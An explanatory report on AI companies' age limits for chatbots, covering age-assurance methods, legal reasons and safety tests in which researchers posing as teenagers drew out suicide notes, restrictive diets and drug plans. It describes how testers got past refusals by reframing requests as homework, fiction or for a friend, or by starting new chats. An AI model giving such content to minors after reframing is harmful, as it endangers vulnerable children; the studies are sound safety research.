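# Why AI companies restrict or verify minors' access to chatbots

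## Age limits on chatbots and how to judge a company's reasons

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini help with homework, letters or code. Others, such as Character.AI, let people talk with invented characters, which some users come to treat as friends or partners. A product used this way is called a companion chatbot. Nearly all the companies behind these products limit their use by minors (people under 18). Some bar minors, some give them a restricted version, and several now check ages instead of taking the user's word.

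AI companies say they set age limits to protect children. Critics point to lawsuits, new laws, bad press and the wish to sell adults a less restricted product. The reason matters to parents and legislators because it affects how long a limit will last and how much it will cover. A company that restricts minors only because a family has sued it may loosen the limits once the case ends, and one that acts only because a statute requires it will probably do no more than the statute demands.

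### Exclusion, teen versions and supervised access

Anthropic limits Claude, its consumer chatbot, to adults. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, users confirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over, and the company disables accounts that show signs of use by a minor. Character.AI admits teenagers from age 13, or 16 in the EU, according to Internet Matters, an online-safety organisation. Since 25 November 2025, it has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead offer them activities such as making videos and stories with its characters.

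OpenAI built a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in this version. It limits sensitive content, steers students away from copying finished homework, and is meant to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings. Meta also restricts teenagers, but within its ordinary apps. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) describes an assistant that stays open to teenagers with default protections, while a January 2026 update closes Meta's AI characters to them worldwide. Microsoft lets users aged 13 and over use its Copilot assistant and limits some features for younger users.

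Under supervised access, an adult decides whether a child can use a chatbot. Google sets 13 as the usual minimum age for managing one's own account, but lets a parent turn on Gemini for a younger child through Family Link, its parental-control app. *Gemini Under 13*, a review by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, calls Gemini for under-13s the first major chatbot intended for that age group. The review found that it still produces unsuitable material and advises parents to sit with their child during use. Schools can also decide on access through institution-managed accounts, which a school or district controls under its own contract with the company. Microsoft, for example, has a separate Copilot product for students aged 13 and over.

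Grok's rule also depends on parents, though less visibly. SpaceXSI, which runs Grok and was formerly called xAI, requires teenagers to have a parent's permission (*Terms of Service*, 2026). Common Sense Media found that the company does not enforce this.

| Chatbot | Who may use it | What changes for minors | How the company establishes age | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 and over | Automatic placement in ChatGPT for Teens | Stated age and age prediction | OpenAI, August 2026 |
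| Claude | 18 and over | No access | Stated age and account signals, then a selfie, identity document or digital ID | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Gemini | 13 and over in most countries; younger with a parent's approval | Extra content filters; no supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK | Google Account; Family Link for younger children | Google, undated |
| Meta AI | Teenagers and adults | Assistant with protections; no AI characters | Stated birthday and age prediction | Mosseri and Wang, updated January 2026 |
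| Character.AI | 13 and over; 16 in the EU | No open-ended chat | Stated age, plus an age-assurance system announced in October 2025 | Internet Matters, undated; Fortune, October 2025 |
| Grok | 13 and over, with a parent's permission until 18 | Safeguards where the law requires them | Self-reported birthdate | SpaceXSI, October 2026; Common Sense Media, undated |
| Copilot | 13 and over; higher in some countries | No personalised ads; no personalisation from past chats | No check described | Microsoft, August 2026 |

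Character.AI's row may become outdated. The company announced on 12 October, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Its platform is still running, but the company will wind it down if no suitable buyer appears.

### How companies find out a user's age

Age assurance covers all the ways of establishing a user's age, and the methods differ mostly in how much they require of the user. In self-declaration, the user enters a birthdate that nobody checks. Internet Matters found that on Character.AI, a child who enters too low an age gets an error message and cannot immediately try again, but anyone can open an account by entering an age between 13 and 17.

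Age prediction uses a model to guess from account data and behaviour whether a user is a minor. OpenAI's model, for example, considers the hours at which a person is active. Users don't have to provide any new information, but the company has to analyse the behaviour of adults as well as minors. The guess can also change, and OpenAI warns that it may move an account to the teen version even after its owner has used the adult one.

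Facial age estimation software estimates a user's age from a selfie without revealing their name. Checking an identity document is more reliable but reveals far more, usually a name, an exact date of birth and a photograph. Companies often pass this work to a specialist. Anthropic uses Yoti, which offers both methods, deletes the images after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. People who already have Yoti's digital ID app can share only that they are over 18. In either case, users still have to trust Yoti with their data.

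Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve intrusive age checks for people flagged by a less intrusive method. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager keeps a working account with restrictions, whereas an adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor loses access until they pass the check.

*Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) argues that the law should require such checks. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objects that checking all users inconveniences adults and forces companies to collect more personal data. Ambrose proposes that parents set a "child flag" once on a device and that apps with age-restricted content be required to check for it. The flag would reveal almost nothing about users, but because it is optional, it would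 not protect children whose parents never set it.

### Why 13 and 18

The threshold of 13 comes from privacy law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, requires companies to obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. For a service aimed at the general public, this duty begins once the company actually knows that a user is under 13. People often type personal details into chatbots, so the simplest course is to exclude children under 13. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Services Agreement (Legacy)*, an archived contract with legal notes, links Microsoft's under-13 clause to COPPA. European law sets the equivalent age at 16 but lets each EU country lower it to as young as 13, which is consistent with the variation in Google's minimum ages: 14 in Austria, 15 in the Czech Republic and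 16 in Croatia. None of these ages is based on research into when a chatbot becomes safe to use.

Eighteen is the age of adulthood in nearly every US state, and a minor can usually back out of a contract. A chatbot's terms of service are a contract, and they often limit what the user can claim from the company. SpaceXSI therefore requires a teenager's parent to accept the terms too and take responsibility for all use of the service. Eighteen is also the customary minimum age for sexual material, so a company that wants to offer it to adults has a reason to find out which users are adults.

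### Three legal terms

To prove negligence, an injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for holding chatbot companies to a legal duty of care instead of relying on their voluntary commitments.

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product or missing warnings. In many US states, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, though in disputes over design, courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible. Defendants can argue that a chatbot is not a "product".

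Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. A person defamed in a forum post can therefore usually sue the writer but not the forum. This immunity much less clearly applies to AI companies than to social networks, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

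Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a plaintiff from using a later safety measure as proof that the earlier product was defective or its maker negligent, and many states have similar rules. A company facing a lawsuit therefore has less reason to fear that a jury will treat a new age gate (any rule or screen that sorts users by age) as an admission of fault.

### Four kinds of evidence about motive

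A company's stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest, because it would say it cares about children whether or not it did. They become more useful when they include something the company didn't need to say. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) gives protecting teenagers as its purpose, but adds that sorting users by age also lets the company "treat adults like adults". SpaceXSI promises safeguards for minors "as required by applicable law", which is a plain statement of compliance.

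The timing of an announcement is better evidence of a company's reasons, but it is easy to read too much into it. Meta announced its pause on AI characters for teenagers on 23 January 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that this was days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and wanted its promised parental controls to apply to that version. The trial date makes it plausible that legal pressure prompted the pause, as critics argue. But OpenAI, which was not part of that trial, announced its age-prediction rollout the same week. Ambrose counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states by August 2026, so almost any announcement will fall close to some legal threat. A fairer test is whether companies that did not face a particular lawsuit or law made the same change at the same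 time.

Internal documents, such as emails, draft policies and research findings, can show what executives knew and what trade-offs they considered. They reach the public through leaks or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. The public sees only a selection, because plaintiffs' lawyers publish the damaging pages and companies can usually keep legal advice secret. A company that nobody has sued may seem more responsible only because its emails are still private.

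Readers can also judge a company's reasons by what it gives up, whether users, revenue or data. Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, reported that under 10% of Character.AI's users gave an age below 18. By that count, the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors affected a small share of its users, though the true share was probably higher, since some minors will have claimed to be adults. A company can also reduce what it gives up without announcing it. On its page for the older Copilot app, Microsoft rules out training AI models on the chats of under-18s. Its page for the version released in August 2026 keeps the limit on personalised ads but omits that promise, which may or may not reflect a change in practice.

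### What each motive predicts

If fear of liability drives a company, its changes should follow lawsuits and address the harms described in the complaints. A company that fears bad press should make narrower changes, mostly to the behaviour that reporters wrote about. xAI's recent changes to Grok look like a response to bad press. Common Sense Media reports that xAI changed how it offered image generation after an outcry over users who had Grok digitally undress people in photographs. The organisation's review still found that the only age check at sign-up was a self-reported birthdate.

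If a company restricts minors' access to comply with a law, the restriction should match the law's wording and apply when and where the law does. Google's decision to withhold Gemini from supervised accounts in much of Europe seems to fit this pattern, although Google gives no reason for it. By contrast, OpenAI describes its age prediction on a page written for Brazil's child-protection law but runs the same kind of system in other countries, so the law is a better explanation for the page than for the system.

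A company has a commercial reason to restrict minors if they bring in little money, or if separating them lets it sell adults a less restricted product. It may also have a commercial reason to offer teenagers their own version rather than ban them, because they can become subscribers as adults. Since commercial gain could explain either choice, it deserves little weight as an explanation without supporting figures or documents.

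A company that is genuinely concerned about children can be expected to restrict their access before outside pressure arrives, even if doing so significantly hurts its business. Lawsuits and bills are now so common that few recent decisions can meet the first condition, so the harm to the company's business is the more usable test.

These motives often coincide. Liability law makes harm expensive, so an executive who fears a verdict and a colleague who fears another death may back the same rule. It is sometimes possible to establish whether one motive would have been enough without the others. Character.AI's ban followed a series of lawsuits, as we would expect if the company feared liability. Yet Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that it was "the only time in 30 years of litigation"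 that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. Bergman had an interest in saying so, since describing the ban as an acceptance of responsibility helps the families' case.

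## Tests of chatbots by researchers posing as teenagers

A company that says it restricts minors for their safety assumes that chatbots are dangerous to them. Much of the public evidence for this comes from researchers who open accounts as fictional teenagers, ask about risky subjects and score the replies. The best-known test is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online harms and campaigns for regulation.

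### The 2025 test of ChatGPT

In July 2025, the Center's researchers opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds in the US. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users under 18, but the researchers only had to enter a birthdate.

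The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and used them in conversations of up to two hours, sometimes accepting ChatGPT's offers of further help. Within two minutes, ChatGPT gave Brad a personalised plan for getting drunk, and within 20 it gave Sophie a dangerously restrictive diet. After 72 minutes, it had written suicide notes for Bridget. ChatGPT refused some requests at first, but the researchers got around this by saying the question was for a friend, a presentation or a school project. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these exchanges. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

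Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software query a model. They marked a reply as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the marking, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders. Nearly half of the harmful replies also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

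The 53% figure describes replies to 60 deliberately risky prompts, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. Those replies came from API requests with no registered age, not from the three teenage accounts, so the figure describes what the model would tell anyone who asked.

The API figure may understate how often the app gives harmful replies. The Center got at least one harmful reply to 36 of the 60 prompts through the API, but to 45 of them in the personas' conversations. The Center suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant. The researchers also tended to press on after a refusal, which could explain some of the gap.

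The prompts also varied widely in how dangerous they were. Some were questions that a health website would answer, such as whether steroids make people bigger and taller or which foods relieve stress. Others were requests for help that no responsible adult would give a child. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts, and a reply could count as harmful even if it included a warning. The individual conversations are stronger evidence than the percentage, because a suicide note written for a 13-year-old is unacceptable however the replies are scored.

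The test used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. It took place before ChatGPT had parental controls (September 2025), age prediction (January 2026) or a teen version (August 2026).

### Repeats on newer versions

Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the Center sent 120 prompts each to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, and found that GPT-5 was more likely to give harmful replies and to continue risky conversations.

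The Center, which renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm in 2026, tested ChatGPT again that October, this time using only accounts registered to 13-year-olds. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a blog about chatbot failures, the researchers opened one account each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada and linked each to a parent's account. From each account, they asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation for each one. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

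They then returned to the 71 cases with safe answers and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often presenting the request as homework, research or fiction. This produced harmful answers in 49 of these 71 cases, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the Center did not apply its method consistently across AI products.

The Center changed the number of prompts, the accounts and the way it reached the model, so the fall from 53% to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT became safer. But the newer figures are more relevant to age limits, because OpenAI had been told in every case that the user was 13.

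The October test also checked whether ChatGPT alerted parents. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. But Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian ones received nothing. Both accounts can be accurate if the Center was counting conversations and Brinsa was counting families. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, even though half of ChatGPT's first answers on that topic counted as harmful.

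### A before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August, it ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, which allowed a more direct test of what a restricted version changes. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version.

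ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported that it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It was less reliable at recognising when a teenager needed help. After the launch, it failed to refer the user to a crisis service in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It also still talked like a friend when users treated it as a person, which OpenAI's rules for under-18s are meant to prevent.

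This result is compatible with the Center's finding that 41% of first answers were harmful, because the two groups asked different questions and an answer can make a dangerous act more likely without giving instructions for it. The Center also tested how long the guardrails held against repeated requests. Together, the results suggest that ChatGPT usually refuses the most direct dangerous requests from teenagers but handles indirect or repeated ones much less well.

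OpenAI disputed the Institute's results, telling Fried that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Center's test partly addresses this objection, because its researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts and two of the four parents still received no alert. The Institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so it suspected that alerts depend more on a user's history than on the seriousness of a single message. An earlier Common Sense Media assessment found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation.

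The Institute also registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI did not move the accounts to the teen version, even after many days. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to predict an age, and gives users some extra protection in the meantime. This is a reasonable way to avoid misclassifying adults because of one remark, but a teenager who lies about their age at sign-up may use ChatGPT for some time without the full protections.

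Both testers have a stake in the subject. Newsroom America notes that the Center's research is helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from the AI industry, including makers of products it reviews, but says it alone decides what to publish. In August, the Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had been more favourable to OpenAI, calling the promised eating-disorder alerts and published under-18 evaluations "the right commitments".

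### OpenAI's own under-18 evaluations

OpenAI began publishing those evaluations in August 2026, in the system card for an update to ChatGPT. A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores in six categories, where 1 is the best possible score. The table compares the model ChatGPT used in June with its August replacement.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
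|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI built the tests from some of its hardest real conversations and warns that the scores don't show how often failures occur in normal use. It describes gains in two categories but says it found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models, so the gains may be due to chance.

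Even so, the company's low scores for eating disorders are consistent with the Center's 2025 test, in which eating disorders produced the highest share of harmful replies. Bias on either side is unlikely to explain the result, since the company and its critics found the same weakness using different methods.

The August card also describes tests, not specific to minors, in which a simulated user tries over many messages to draw out an unsafe reply. The self-harm score fell from 0.967 for the June model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI says it saw no such decline when it tried the model with actual users. The simulated result still fits the Center's experience that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

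In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI had built the under-18 rules into the model's later training. The Center found its 41% figure a month later, but it tested the free version of ChatGPT, which may not have used Astra. OpenAI ran its own evaluations with its under-18 protections switched on, so the scores apply only to teenagers whom it has correctly identified.

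### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

Many minors could receive harmful answers from chatbots. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, compared with about half of adults, according to the *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots by Virginia's legislative staff. A 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. Four in ten named ChatGPT, far more than any other consumer chatbot. Many of these children are below ChatGPT's minimum age of 13.

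In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of US teenagers said they had used an "AI companion". Critics of chatbots often quote this figure, but as the Center explains in *Fake Friend*, the term covered general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as products like Character.AI. About a third of the teenagers who used companions said they did so for social interaction or relationships, including emotional support, friendship and romance. That would be roughly a quarter of all US teenagers.

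OpenAI's leaders knew about this kind of use before the Center published its test. In July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said it was "a really common thing with young people" to feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. He called this "emotional overreliance" and said OpenAI was trying to work out what to do about it. His remark is some evidence that OpenAI did not invent its concern to answer critics, although he was speaking of young people in general, including young adults.

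### Harmful answers and harm to minors

Adult researchers ran all of these tests from a script, with no teenagers taking part, and measured only the text of the chatbots' answers. To estimate the harm to children, we also need to know how often teenagers ask such questions, how many act on the answers, and how many would have found the same information elsewhere. The last point matters because the Center itself drew on self-harm forums when writing its prompts. A chatbot could do more harm than a forum because it tailors its answers and responds at once, or less because it may show a crisis line or alert a parent, which a forum is unlikely to do. Tests of outputs can't show which effect is larger.

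OpenAI's defence has the same limitation. The company told Fried that its data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18, but that increase doesn't show whether anyone called a hotline or felt better for doing so.

Surveys of use don't measure effects either. If teenagers who confide in chatbots are lonelier than others, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were already lonely. Following the same teenagers for a year or more would show which came first, though something else, such as trouble at home, could still cause both. A trial could rule that out by randomly assigning teenagers to different versions of a chatbot, or to less use of one, and comparing their wellbeing afterwards. Few ethics committees would let researchers expose vulnerable teenagers to a version they believed dangerous, so a trial would probably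 have to compare ordinary use with something safer.

Studies of adults are an uncertain substitute for studies of minors, because the case for an age limit depends on minors being more vulnerable than adults, and a study without minors cannot test that. OpenAI's system cards refer cautiously to harms that "may have outsized or more severe impacts" on users under 18. Individual deaths, which later sections discuss, show how serious the harm could be, but not how common it is or how often a chatbot helps.

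A company can act without waiting for such studies. When the possible harm is a child's death and the precaution itself does little harm, weak evidence of an effect can be enough. The harm done by the precaution therefore matters as much as the evidence of danger, and teenagers lose more from a complete ban than from a restricted version.

### Do the tests justify excluding minors?

The argument for excluding minors is roughly that chatbots sometimes give them dangerous answers, companies have not reliably prevented this, and a child without access cannot receive such answers. The tests support the first two claims well. The Center's 2026 results in particular count against the view that a teen version solves the problem, because ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

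Even so, the testers disagree about the remedy. In 2025, the Center asked OpenAI to enforce its own rules, design safer products and introduce meaningful age restrictions. The last request could mean a limited version of ChatGPT or a ban. The Youth AI Safety Institute goes further and asks OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them something safe. Neither group considers harmful answers in themselves a reason to keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots.

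One objection to excluding teenagers from chatbots is that they would lose something useful. OpenAI says that AI helps them learn, create and explore ideas. The company has an interest in saying so, but Common Sense Media also found in its earlier assessment that ChatGPT worked best for learning and creativity. How much students learn depends on how they use it. In the teen version, they can select "Show me the answer" and skip the tutoring Study mode is supposed to provide.

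Emotional support is harder to assess. Teenagers may ask a chatbot questions they are too embarrassed to ask a parent, and some might otherwise ask nobody. Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use AI for emotional support at all, and the missed crisis referrals are a good reason for that advice. If the main benefit is in schoolwork and the main danger is in intimate conversation, a company could allow one and limit the other. This is a reason to offer teenagers a restricted version rather than exclude them, provided the restrictions work.

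The other objection is that excluded teenagers will use something less safe. Some may stay on the same product and claim to be adults. On ChatGPT, they could then lose the teen version's protections, as the Institute's adult-registered accounts illustrate. Others may switch to a competitor, which could easily have weaker safeguards. The Center and CNN published an investigation in March 2026 that tested ten popular chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland. Eight of the ten helped the supposed teenagers plan violent attacks, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

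That test shows that worse products were available, but it doesn't show that teenagers move to them. It also covered violence, and a chatbot that handles violence badly may handle eating disorders well. Displacement is probably strongest when one company acts alone, because teenagers can easily switch to its competitors. A law that covers every major chatbot leaves fewer alternatives, although small or foreign services may ignore it. Even a weak barrier can reduce use, since some teenagers will not bother to lie about their age or look for a substitute.

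The displacement argument is also convenient for companies, which can use it to defend keeping teenagers as customers. It deserves more weight when a company can show how many teenagers returned under adult birthdates after a ban, how many switched to other chatbots, and how many stopped using chatbots.

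## Anthropic's adults-only rule for Claude

Anthropic excludes all minors from Claude, whereas its main competitors admit at least some teenagers. In December 2025, at the end of a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic said it does this because younger users are "at a heightened risk of adverse effects from conversations with AI ...". It did not name the effects or cite research on them. The rest of the post dealt with suicide, self-harm and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), so these are probably among the dangers it had in mind.

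This argument is incomplete. A higher risk for younger users is a reason to treat them differently, but OpenAI accepts much the same premise and offers a teen version. To justify excluding minors, Anthropic would also have to argue that a restricted Claude would still be too dangerous or that building one is not worth the effort, and its post argues neither.

### The rule is older than the lawsuits

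Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) required users to be at least 18 when it took effect on 3 February 2024, and the rule may be older. Megan Garcia filed the first widely reported lawsuit over a minor's death, against Character.AI, in October 2024, so neither her case nor later ones can explain why Anthropic chose 18. Anthropic could still have chosen it for fear of such lawsuits, which its lawyers could have foreseen.

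The 2024 terms gave no reason for the age limit, but other clauses suggest a contractual one. One clause capped Anthropic's liability at $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever was greater, and another made users cover the company's losses if their breach of the terms led to a claim. Anthropic could not have relied on either clause against a 15-year-old, who could usually have backed out of the contract. The wording of the age rule also fits this explanation, because it required users to be 18 or old enough to consent to the service where they lived, whichever was higher.

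The December 2025 post came 22 months after those terms took effect, so the protective reason it gives may better explain why Anthropic keeps the rule than why it adopted it.

### From a sign-up question to account suspension

The first barrier, self-declaration at sign-up, stops only minors who are honest or who didn't expect the question.

The second depends on what users write. According to the December post, if someone gives an age under 18 in a conversation, a classifier (a small AI model that scans chats for particular content) flags it for review. Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. The company was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of youth. It did not list those signs, which are hard to choose because parents and teachers also write about homework, exams and arguments at school.

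By May 2026, Anthropic's help page described a stricter procedure. The company now disables accounts "based on indicators of minor activity" and reinstates them only if the user passes Yoti's check. In December, it had spoken of disabling accounts "confirmed to belong to minors". The new procedure should catch more minors, since few who want to keep their accounts will confirm their age, but it also requires wrongly flagged adults to prove theirs.

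A third barrier relies on app stores, which some US states now require to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the company uses this information to stop under-18s from creating an account or signing in through Claude's mobile app, and is introducing the block state by state. A teenager can't get past it by typing a different birthdate into Claude, because the age comes from an Apple or Google account that a parent may have set up years earlier. But Anthropic describes the block only for the mobile app, so a teenager may still be able to use Claude in a browser.

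### Identity checks through Persona

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users to prove who they are. Another company, Persona, runs these identity checks, which require a government-issued document and a live selfie. Press reports often treat them as age checks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, for example, called the Persona system an "age-verification mechanism" and traced it to Anthropic's December statement about flagging minors.

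Anthropic contributed to the confusion in June 2026 by publishing a privacy policy that covers age and identity checks together and allows either "in certain circumstances". Biometric Update's *Update on identity age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* noted that the policy doesn't specify those circumstances. The two systems also overlap, because Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists under-18 use among the reasons the company may ban someone after an identity check. A teenager asked for identification for another reason can therefore still lose the account because of their age.

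| Check | What triggers it | What the user provides | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-store age signal | Apple or Google account shows an age under 18 | Nothing new | Ask Apple or Google to change the recorded age |
| Yoti age check | Anthropic detects signs of a minor | A selfie, an identity document or proof of age from Yoti's app | Pass the check to get the account back |
| Persona identity check | "Certain circumstances" | A government-issued document and a live selfie | Try again, then contact Anthropic |

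Much of the suspicion about "age checks" on Claude concerned Persona rather than the adults-only rule. The Trump administration had recently ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some users thought the company would use the checks to find out who was American. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, replied that the policy change applied to "a small subset of users" and had nothing to do with those models. Gizmodo added that most US driving licences don't show citizenship. Anthropic's reasons for using Persona, whatever they were, tell us little about why it excludes minors, because that rule is more than two years older.

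### Adults whom Anthropic mistakes for minors

Anthropic's help pages don't give an error rate for its age signals, but even an accurate classifier could suspend many adults. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users in a hypothetical service are minors, and that the classifier catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of adults. It would flag about 10 adults, so more than a third of the suspended accounts would belong to adults. If it wrongly flagged 3% of adults, it would suspend about 29 of them, compared with 18 minors. The proportion of suspensions that were mistaken would also rise as minors left, because adults would make up more of the remaining users.

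Most adults whom Anthropic wrongly suspends can probably solve the problem with a selfie, but for some even that is difficult. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) sought help in May with an age check that appears to have been Claude's. In November, Seamus reported that Yoti's app was accessible but that positioning one's face for the camera was a problem. This single account doesn't establish how often such trouble occurs. But anyone who can't see whether their face is in the frame could run into it, and photographing a document also requires aiming the camera.

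App stores can also get a user's age wrong, and Anthropic says it can't correct those mistakes. An adult whose Google or Apple account shows the wrong age has to contact that company. If the account belongs to a family group, the adult may need help from the parent who entered the age.

Banning minors entirely makes it harder to choose how sensitive the classifier should be, because a flagged adult loses the whole account and not just some features. If Anthropic flags accounts on weak evidence, it will interrupt the work of paying adults, but if it waits for strong evidence, more minors will keep using a product that has no teen version.

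### What testers found when they posed as teenagers

Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) posed as users aged 13 to 17 and gave false ages to get accounts. They tested Claude's website and app in January and February, on free and paid plans, and avoided tricks more sophisticated than a typical teenager might try. The organisation rated Claude a "moderate" risk and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice or emotional support.

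Within a single conversation, Claude did well. When testers showed signs of self-harm or a mental health crisis, it offered a way to call or text a helpline without leaving the app, and it held its position when they argued or changed the subject. When one tester described symptoms of psychosis and refused to seek help, Claude made clear it would not simply carry on. It told another tester, who considered it a close friend, that it couldn't be a friend, and asked about people in the tester's life. It also lacked the streaks, rewards and notifications that other products use to bring people back.

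Much of this protection disappeared when a tester opened a new chat. Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, then gave it in detail when they asked again in a new conversation. This could happen even with its memory feature on. Testers also got around the safeguards by presenting requests as fiction, and one obtained a realistic suicide note this way. In other cases, Claude undermined its own warnings, for instance by cautioning against self-harm and then explaining how to hide the scars.

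Claude's handling of age had the same weakness. It often asked testers how old they were before discussing sensitive subjects, and treated them as teenagers if they dodged the question. But it did not ask consistently, and any suspicion that a user was a minor did not carry over to a new chat. Users could also claim to be adults, which Claude might then store in its profile of them, or they could delete age information from that profile.

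Claude kept talking to testers even when it had substantial evidence that they were teenagers. Common Sense Media thought it should have refused or ended the chat. This behavior is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, a month before the tests began, that it flagged self-identified minors and disabled their accounts. The testers may have revealed their age through hints that the classifier missed, or the reviews may have been slow. Testing ended on 25 February, so the assessment can't show how well Anthropic's procedure works as described in May.

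The results give some support to Anthropic's stated reason. So do its own tests from December 2025, in which Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that indicated a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations on the subject. Anthropic ran these tests without the instructions that Claude normally receives before a chat, and it did not report results for minors separately. Still, it knew that one of its best models mishandled about one in seven of the longer conversations, which is a serious reason to keep vulnerable users away.

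But the results don't suggest that Claude is unusually dangerous. Common Sense Media's research arm later gave even ChatGPT for Teens a worse rating. The tests took place months apart, so the ratings don't allow a strict ranking, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic excludes teenagers because Claude is worse for them than the chatbots that admit them. Claude already responds firmly in a crisis and refuses to act as a friend, which is part of what a good teen version would need.

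### Minors can use Claude through other companies

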